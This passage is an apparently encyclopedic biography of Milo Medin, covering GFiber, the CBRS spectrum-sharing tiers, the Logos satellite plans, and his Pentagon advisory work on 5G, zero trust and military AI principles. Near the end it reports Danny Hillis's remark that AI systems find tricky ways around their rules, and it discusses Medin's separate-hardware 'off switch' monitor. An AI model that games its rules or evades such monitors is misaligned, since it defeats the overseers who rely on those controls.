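The business survived, and by 2025 its fiber ran past about 2.8 million homes and other locations in 15 states, according to Fierce Network's *GFiber to merge with Astound after Alphabet sells majority stake*. That figure counts places that could buy the service, so the number of customers is lower. Stonepeak, Radiate Holdings and Google Fiber's *Joint Application* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator, gives the business's reach as 46 cities in 19 states. The filing covers all of Google Fiber's subsidiaries, including the internet provider Webpass, which may explain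 the higher count of states. The top plan in 2026 offered 8 Gbit/s for $150 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's GFiber internet business is merging with Astound Broadband*.

In March 2026 Google Fiber formally shortened its name to GFiber (Broadband Breakfast, *GFiber Drops 'Google' from Name as Astound Merger Nears*, 2026). That month it also announced a merger with Astound Broadband, a cable and fiber operator (GFiber, 2026). Astound's owner, the investment firm Stonepeak, would hold a majority of the combined company, and Alphabet would keep a large minority share. GFiber's executives would run it. The companies expected to close the deal in the last quarter of 2026, subject to regulators' approval. California's review was at an early stage in May, when *Email Ruling Setting Pre Hearing Conference* (Fortune, 2026) called a first conference on the application.

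### Sharing a band with the Navy

Medin's other main task at Google was radio spectrum. The federal government holds large blocks of it, many for military radars that operate only in some places and at some times. Traditionally, the government frees a band for commercial use by moving its own equipment elsewhere and auctioning exclusive licenses, but this had become slow and expensive. In 2012 federal officials estimated that clearing one 95 MHz band would take ten years and cost $18 billion.

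That July, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed that government and commercial users share spectrum instead. It recommended opening 1,000 MHz of federal spectrum to sharing and suggested starting with a band used by naval radar. Medin served on the working group behind the report, according to Ole Miss. The group reported jointly, so there is no way to tell which ideas were his.

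The FCC adopted rules for the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) in 2015. They cover the 150 MHz between 3,550 and 3,700 MHz and create three tiers of users:

- **Incumbents** were there first. They are mainly Navy radars, along with some satellite ground stations, and everyone else must avoid interfering with them.
- **Priority users** buy licenses at auction for 10 MHz channels in a particular county. They can hold up to 70 MHz in all in each county, and the rules protect them from the lowest tier.
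- **General users** pay nothing for a license and may use any channel the other two tiers leave free. They have no protection from interference.

A database called a Spectrum Access System enforces the order. Before a base station transmits, it reports its location, antenna height and other details to the database. The database calculates how far the signal would travel, checks who else is using the band nearby, and assigns a channel and a maximum power. The station must keep checking in to renew its permission.

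The Navy does not want to publish the movements of its ships, so the database cannot look up where the radars are. Companies have therefore put sensors along the coasts to detect radar pulses. When a radar is active, the sensors send the database its frequencies and the stretch of water it is in, but not the ship's identity or exact position.

A warehouse near the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, might run a private network for its scanners and forklifts. The warehouse is a general user, and its base station transmits between 3,600 and 3,620 MHz. At noon, a ship offshore might switch on a radar in the same range.

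1. A coastal sensor detects the pulses and alerts the database.
2. The database adds up the interference that all the stations in the area could cause the radar. It works out which ones must leave the channel. A weak indoor station farther inland might be able to stay.
3. The warehouse's station has to go. The database withdraws its permission and offers it 3,660 to 3,680 MHz, which is free at that location.
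4. The station must obey within 60 seconds of receiving the instruction. By 12:05, 300 seconds after the alert, the database must confirm that the station has moved or gone silent.
5. The scanners and forklifts reconnect on the new channel.

If no other channel were free, the station would have to shut down until the radar left. A priority license would not let the warehouse stay on the channel either, because the Navy has priority over both commercial tiers. But the database would search for another channel for the license holder, and could move general users to free one.

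In January 2020, the FCC approved the first four CBRS databases for full commercial service, built by Google, CommScope, Federated Wireless and Sony. Silicon Flatirons credits Medin with leading Google's spectrum work, including its database and its cloud software for planning radio networks, and with the "development and fielding" of CBRS. Medin has said that he "ran" the CBRS effort at Google. His description is more accurate than crediting him with CBRS as a whole, since the FCC wrote the rules and rival companies built their own databases.

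### The case for exclusive licenses

Mobile carriers and their trade association, CTIA, have long preferred spectrum that the government has cleared and licensed to one company. A carrier that spends billions of dollars on a network wants to be sure it can use its channels at any time. CBRS also limits an outdoor base station to 50 watts in each 10 MHz channel. In the band just above, carriers can use about 300 times as much power per megahertz in cities. At lower power, each base station covers a smaller area, so a carrier needs more of them to serve the same territory.

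Auction prices support their argument. Bidders paid about $4.6 billion for the 70 MHz of CBRS priority licenses in 2020, or $65 million per megahertz. A few months later they paid $81 billion for 280 MHz in the band above, or $290 million per megahertz.

Supporters of sharing reply that those prices leave out the value of the free part of the band, which a factory, school or rural internet provider can use without bidding against a national carrier. The priority licenses also went to 228 bidders, including cable companies and electric utilities as well as carriers. Exclusive licenses would have required the Navy to move its radars first, or to keep them away from much of the coast where many Americans live.

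The two sides are partly describing different uses. CBRS suits a local network at a port or on a campus, where low power isn't much of a drawback and helps neighbors reuse the same channel. It is a poor substitute for exclusive spectrum when a carrier wants to cover a whole state. In 2018 the FCC partly accommodated the carriers by enlarging the areas covered by priority licenses and extending the license terms from three years to ten.

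CBRS had roughly 400,000 base stations by 2024. That year federal agencies relaxed the assumptions behind the radar protection zones. After the change, about 240 million people lived in areas where the service could run without interruption. But AT&T proposed moving CBRS to lower frequencies and auctioning its current band for high-power use. Cable companies and other CBRS users objected. In July 2025 Congress ordered the auction of at least 800 MHz of spectrum and did not exempt the CBRS band, leaving the long-term future of CBRS unsettled.

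Medin also helped Google spin out Aalyria, a company that makes laser communication terminals and software for managing networks whose parts move.

### Logos Space

Medin founded Logos Space Services in 2023. In a SpaceNews Q&A published on April 13, 2026, he said that the investor Thomas Tull had asked him to look into satellite jamming, and that Tull deserved to be called a cofounder. Logos plans a satellite constellation for companies and governments in low Earth orbit, at an altitude of 870 to 925 kilometers.

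Logos would connect a customer's own sites to one another, whereas SpaceX's Starlink mainly connects consumers to the public internet. Rama Akella, Logos's head of engineering and formerly Starlink's network architect, compared the service to a "long, stretchy wire" between two buildings in Via Satellite's *Bringing LEO to Private Networks* (2026). A terminal on the first roof would send data up to a satellite, and lasers would pass it from satellite to satellite until one above the second building sent it down. The data would not have to pass through the public internet or any ground station in between, and it would travel equally fast in both directions.

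The network forwards the data without reading the internet addresses inside the packets. Medin's reason is security, as he said attackers had moved on from computers to the firewalls and other equipment that companies use to protect private traffic on the public internet. A separate network gives attackers fewer places to attack, but it doesn't help if a computer in the customer's office is already compromised.

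The defense against jamming starts with the choice of frequencies. An antenna of a given size produces a narrower beam at a higher frequency. From 900 kilometers up, a half-meter antenna covers a spot roughly 55 kilometers across at 12 GHz and about 14 at 48 GHz. A jammer outside the smaller spot has much less effect on the satellite's reception. Narrow beams also cause less interference to other systems.

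Medin also argues that Logos's terminals would be less exposed to jamming because they could point straight up, even near the equator. Geostationary satellites stay above the equator, and many low-orbit systems must avoid transmitting in line with them, so their customers' terminals cannot point straight up there. Logos's customers would transmit on frequencies that no geostationary satellites use, so their terminals could. Antennas pointing straight up would pick up less from a jammer on the ground, whose signal arrives from the side after passing through buildings and trees. This advantage may shrink in the United States, because the FCC replaced its limits on interference with geostationary satellites in May 2026.

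High-frequency signals also fade in rain. Logos would raise the power of the affected beam, and Medin hoped to use 17 GHz as a backup in the heaviest weather. Akella said no existing customer terminal works with the system, so Logos has to design one. He expected adapting 5G technology to take about two years.

### Approval, money and delay

Logos first applied for 3,960 satellites and later raised the number to 4,178. The FCC acted on the application on January 30, according to its February 6 notice, *Actions Taken* (2026). It approved all 4,178 satellites but deferred some parts of the application and denied others. In some frequencies, Logos must accept interference from others and cause none itself, and it had to reach a technical agreement with the satellite operator Iridium. Medin said the deferred parts did not change his near-term plans.

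On August 26 the FCC approved, with conditions, a modification that Logos had requested in February. The FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026) of August 28 lists the decision under "Granted in Part/Deferred in Part" and does not describe the change.

In November 2024 Medin told SpaceNews that Logos could serve customers worldwide with 1,067 of the 4,178 satellites. The first group of 325 would serve latitudes up to 32 degrees north and south of the equator, which leaves out all of Europe and most of the United States.

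Medin said in 2024 that he had the financial commitments to launch the first groups. Tull's investment firm, US Innovative Technologies, led a $50 million funding round the next year. Amazon planned to spend more than $10 billion on a constellation of 3,236 satellites, or about $3 million each. At that rate, Logos's first 325 would cost about $1 billion. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure also includes factories and a consumer service, but Logos needs far more money than it has announced. Medin said he would raise the money in stages and did not expect financing to be the main problem if customers still wanted the service.

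The schedule has already slipped from 2024, when Logos aimed to launch its first satellites in 2027. By April 2026 Medin hoped to start launching "at the very end of 2028" and begin service in 2029. He blamed the shortage of launches and the readiness of satellite buses, the basic spacecraft that carry the communications equipment. In May Akella said five possible suppliers were doing paid studies and that Logos would choose one by mid or late summer. The company plans no demonstration satellites, so its first test in orbit will use production spacecraft. Medin said he would have no firm launch date until Logos had signed its bus and launch contracts.

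## Advising the Pentagon on 5G, network security and AI, from 2016

While at Google, Medin also spent several years as an unpaid adviser to the Pentagon. Secretary of Defense Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 to bring in ideas from the technology industry and universities, and Medin joined that year. Its first chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive when the company hired Medin, a connection that may have helped Medin get the appointment.

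### What the board could do

The board could not spend money, issue orders or set policy. It voted on recommendations in public meetings, and the Pentagon decided which to adopt. It also held closed sessions and wrote classified papers. Members "work for free", Schmidt said at a meeting in Austin, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020). They did have access to defense agencies, and by mid-2017 they had visited the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the Pentagon's budget office, among others.

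The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for July 12 illustrate Medin's contribution. The board met at Moffett Field, next to his old workplace at Ames, to vote on a plan for collecting and sharing military data. Medin said that machine learning depends on training data, and that if data wasn't collected from a fighter plane or destroyer after a mission, it was lost permanently. He wanted the Pentagon to decide which data was most useful and find a way to extract it without modifying the ships and planes.

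He also thought the Pentagon bought software badly because it had designed its purchasing system for hardware. On one Navy ship, board members had seen vacuum tubes from the 1950s or 1960s still measuring depth. The computer that helped steer the ship had moved from Windows 98 to Windows XP only a few months earlier, although Microsoft had stopped supporting XP in 2014. Old software, unlike an old tube, has security holes that attackers know about. Medin said the problem was "absolutely solvable" if people who understood software did the buying and the Pentagon got the source code to test.

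Medin attended the board's meeting on October 31, 2019, but the minutes for March 5, 2020 do not list him. He may have missed only that meeting, but he must have left the board by February 2021, when the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards.

### Google executives and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses algorithms to interpret aerial images from conflict zones. Employee protests led Google to drop out of it in 2018, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. In July of that year, Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board and was technical adviser to Alphabet's board, Defense Media Network reported. Medin was a Google vice president.

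Both men were therefore advising a potential customer of their own company. At the 2017 meeting, Schmidt asked whether the data plan would require a cloud computing service, and another member, Michael McQuade, said it eventually would. Google sold cloud services, as did Amazon and Microsoft. Those two companies stood to gain as much from such general advice, but the two men still had a conflict of interest.

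The Pentagon also needed to win back the technology industry. In July 2018 it asked the board to propose ethical principles for AI. When members approved a plan for public consultation that October, workers at several technology companies still opposed military AI projects, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon tech advisers plan public listening tour*. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) described the effort as partly meant to reassure possible partners in Silicon Valley. The board, which included two prominent Google figures, was helping to repair a relationship that Google's staff had disrupted. None of this shows what Medin thought of Maven or whether he had any part in it.

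### The 5G study

Medin's most substantial work for the board drew on his experience with radio spectrum. Medin and Louie (2019) warned in *The 5G Ecosystem* that the United States was building its fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks on the wrong frequencies. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist and the first head of In-Q-Tel, the investment fund set up for the CIA.

They began with bandwidth. A 4G phone can combine up to five channels of 20 MHz each, while a 5G phone can combine five of 100 MHz. To get the full benefit, carriers need hundreds of megahertz of new spectrum, which they can look for in two ranges. Millimeter-wave spectrum, above about 24 GHz, offers plenty of bandwidth, but walls, leaves and the human body block the signal. Frequencies below 6 GHz reach farther and pass through obstacles better, so a carrier needs fewer base stations.

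Most of the world was choosing frequencies between 3 and 5 GHz. In the United States, the federal government, particularly the military, held much of that range, so AT&T and Verizon had concentrated on millimeter waves.

The authors cited an analysis of Verizon's home internet service in Sacramento by the research firm MoffettNathanson. After about six months, roughly 150 base stations could serve only around 6% of residential addresses in the tested areas. Google also modeled national coverage for the board, placing equipment on 72,735 existing towers and rooftops:

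| Share of US population covered | 28 GHz (millimeter wave) | 3.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| At 100 Mbit/s | 11.6% | 57.4% |
| At 1 Gbit/s | 3.9% | 21.2% |

The lower frequency did better even though it had less spectrum in the model, 250 MHz compared with 425 MHz for millimeter waves. Reaching 72% of the population at 100 Mbit/s with millimeter waves would take about 13 million base stations on utility poles and cost $400 billion. That is about $31,000 per base station, or roughly $1,700 per person covered.

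Medin and Louie also argued that the choice of frequencies affected national security. Manufacturers design chips and phones for the frequencies that most of their customers use. If most countries used the 3 and 4 GHz bands while American carriers did not, Chinese companies such as Huawei would supply most of the equipment. US forces overseas would then depend on networks built largely with Chinese parts, even if Washington banned those parts at home.

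The study made four recommendations:

1. The Pentagon should plan to share some of its spectrum below 6 GHz, starting with bands that China already used, because chips for them were on the market. Adding a new band to a phone's radio takes about two years.
2. It should prepare for a "post-Western" wireless world by assuming that attackers can get into any network. It should also keep large amounts of data flowing at all times, so that a surge in traffic does not reveal an operation.
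3. It should push for trade rules that punish insecure products, for example a 75% tariff on goods with backdoors or serious security flaws.
4. The fourth recommendation is classified.

### How well the 5G study has held up

Military officials worried that sharing would crowd their frequencies and weaken their systems. Medin and Louie called these concerns legitimate and did not propose removing existing users from their frequencies. They cited CBRS, the band the Navy shares with commercial users, as a model, but said its process, which took more than five years, was too slow to repeat.

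Google had an interest in this advice because it was about to open a commercial database for CBRS, and more shared bands would mean more customers for such databases. Google had also done the coverage modeling. But millimeter waves are known to travel poorly independently of that modeling, and the Sacramento figures came from an outside firm.

The paper is weaker where it claims that the first country to deploy a wireless generation goes on to dominate it. By the paper's own account, Europe led in 2G and Japan in 3G, and neither kept its lead. The paper also presents too stark a choice between millimeter waves and the military's bands. Sprint already held a large amount of spectrum at 2.5 GHz, and T-Mobile, which bought Sprint in 2020, used it for fast 5G across much of the country.

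The tariff would have been hard to apply. Medin and Louie called poor software development a universal problem, so a tariff on every product with a serious flaw could have covered almost anything containing software. They also wanted allies to adopt the same tariffs, which would have exposed American exports to them.

Events have mostly supported the engineering argument. American carriers now run their wide-area 5G below 6 GHz and reserve millimeter waves for places such as stadiums and busy downtowns. In 2020 the Pentagon agreed to open the 100 MHz between 3.45 and 3.55 GHz, and carriers bid $22.5 billion for it in an auction that ended in January 2022.

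The largest new band came from satellite companies, not the military. Medin and Louie had thought phones could not easily share this band, which is just above CBRS, and had suggested using it for fixed rural service. They had also warned that clearing a band usually took around ten years. The FCC required the carriers that won the new licenses to pay the satellite operators for moving quickly, and carriers began using part of the band in January 2022. The Pentagon has kept most of its own spectrum. When Congress ordered new spectrum auctions in 2025, it exempted 3.1 to 3.45 GHz, which includes much of the range that Medin and Louie had ranked first.

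Their forecast about China was partly right. China had more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024, and Huawei remained the world's largest maker of network equipment. But Britain, which Medin and Louie expected to keep Huawei, ordered its removal from 5G networks in 2020. Apple and Samsung still sell the most phones, and 5G has not given Chinese internet companies the worldwide dominance that Medin and Louie thought likely.

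### Zero trust

The study also urged the Pentagon to adopt zero trust, and the board devoted a separate paper to the subject that summer. The usual way to protect a network is to guard its edge with a firewall, which inspects traffic from outside, while computers inside the network largely trust one another. If a clerk at a base opens an infected attachment, the attacker can use the clerk's computer to try to reach personnel files, maintenance records and other files on the network.

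A zero trust network treats a request from inside like one from anywhere else. When the clerk's computer requests a maintenance record, the system checks who the user is, whether the device is secure and whether a clerk needs that record. It refuses the request if any check fails, and it repeats the checks for every new request. An attacker using the clerk's account can still reach whatever the clerk is allowed to see, so the method limits the damage from a break-in but doesn't prevent one. It also depends on accurate lists of who needs what, which are hard to maintain in an organization with millions of users.

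The paper *The Road to Zero Trust (Security)* lists Kurt DelBene of Microsoft, Medin, and Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology as authors. DelBene presented it on July 10, and members approved it 10 to 0, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). In October they approved further zero trust recommendations, which Murray presented.

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had popularized the term "zero trust" in 2010, and Google had built a similar system for its own staff after Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009. The Pentagon published a technical design for zero trust in 2021 and a strategy in November 2022. By that time, major break-ins at federal agencies and a presidential order had pushed the whole government toward zero trust, so the paper was at most one influence among several. Under the strategy, the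 Pentagon required all its branches to reach a basic level of zero trust by the end of September 2027.

### Five principles for military AI

The board spent 15 months on its AI principles. Members consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists took part in roundtables. The board also tested the principles on realistic scenarios and held a classified session to look for weaknesses. Speakers at the last public hearing included members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019).

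Members narrowed 25 draft principles to five and approved them unanimously at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019. The Pentagon adopted them on February 24, 2020, with changes that appear in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*:

| Principle | Board's proposal | Pentagon's version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for AI's development, use and outcomes | Adds "care" but drops "outcomes" |
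| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand how the system works and can audit it | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Define what the system is for, and test its safety, security and robustness for that use | Tests "effectiveness" instead of robustness |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or a machine can shut it down | Keeps the ability to shut it down, without specifying who or what does so |

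Suppose the Army uses software to find military trucks in drone footage. An officer remains responsible for any strike that follows. Developers check whether the software mistakes one community's farm vehicles for military ones, and keep records of the footage used to train it. The Army should not use it in a snowy city if they tested it only in deserts, and someone must be able to turn it off if it starts flagging ambulances.

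The change to the last principle matters most for AI that acts quickly. The board wanted "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". An automatic cutoff could stop a system that was provoking an enemy before a person had time to react. The Pentagon kept the shutdown requirement for all unintended behavior, which covers escalation, but dropped the reference to an automatic cutoff.

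The board added 12 recommendations for putting the principles into practice. It wanted the Pentagon to issue the principles as formal policy, set up a steering committee under the deputy secretary and check that programs complied. It also wanted the Pentagon to rank its uses of AI by risk, adopting mature technology quickly where little could go wrong and taking more care elsewhere. Three recommendations covered testing, benchmarks and reproducibility. The rest covered staff training, AI engineering, research on deterrence, university research on safety, and an annual conference.

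### What Medin said about AI

Medin's biography calls him a co-author of the principles. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) for October 31, McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, led the discussion of the principles. Both can be true, since the board issued the document under its own name. Medin helped shape it and attended the vote, but he was not its main author. He and Mark Sirangelo also presented a separate plan that day for linking the military's command networks.

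The minutes record that Medin joined a long debate over an "off switch" for AI, but the attached transcript is blank. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, said AI systems were good at finding "very tricky ways around the rules" he gave them, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. Medin told reporters afterward that an off switch would look much like safeguards engineers already use. He said a separate piece of hardware or a dedicated processor would monitor the software to make sure it "never, ever" did certain things.

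Because the watcher is separate, the AI cannot easily rewrite it. But someone has to decide in advance what the AI must never do, and Hillis was worried about behavior that designers do not foresee. Medin's method works best for a clear limit, such as forbidding a drone to fire outside a set area.

Medin expected the Pentagon to face its hardest questions in cyber operations. He said that software on a network has no such boundary and that connected systems can produce consequences people do not easily understand. Switching off the program that started an attack might not stop effects that had already spread to other computers.

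### Objections to the principles

Arms control advocates wanted firmer limits. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because the word "appropriate" could be interpreted in many ways. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized the principles for giving little detail on how the military would apply them in battle.

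Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, replied that the principles were broad on purpose, since specific restrictions could limit what soldiers were able to do and become outdated. He also said the principles were helping to regain the technology industry's support. Schmidt insisted on human control and said there was a line that "should not be crossed". But the board accepted that people could not supervise every decision once the military used AI on a large scale.

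Suchman's criticism is hard to dismiss. The board itself wrote that it did not intend to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities, and none of the principles forbids a particular weapon or use. The principles were more useful as engineering requirements. A program manager can check whether a system has a defined purpose, test results and a way to shut it down, but cannot measure "appropriate levels of judgment".

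### The principles and the board in 2026

For several years the Pentagon built on the principles, including in a 2021 memo on responsible AI and a plan for carrying it out. That changed under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War. His January 2026 AI strategy leaves out the principles and has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, which make the law the only limit on how the military uses what it buys.

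Hegseth also ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy, the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* reported. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI down, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The ethical principles are department policy, not statute, so they have little protection from such a waiver.

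The contract terms soon led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which insisted in February that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the case went to court, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June President Trump signed a memorandum that calls for rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies, bans its use for unlawful surveillance, and lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Testing, the core of the "reliable" principle, therefore still has official backing, but the five principles no longer guide the Pentagon's AI strategy.

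On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved the Defense Innovation Board's merger with the older Defense Science Board into a new board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). By May the new board had 33 members, and the Department of War did not list Medin among them. Its first assignments concerned a missile test site in the Pacific and the Pentagon's software delivery, a problem Medin had raised in 2017. The Defense Innovation Board had debated and voted in public, while the Defense Science Board met in private. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon had not said which practice the new board would follow.
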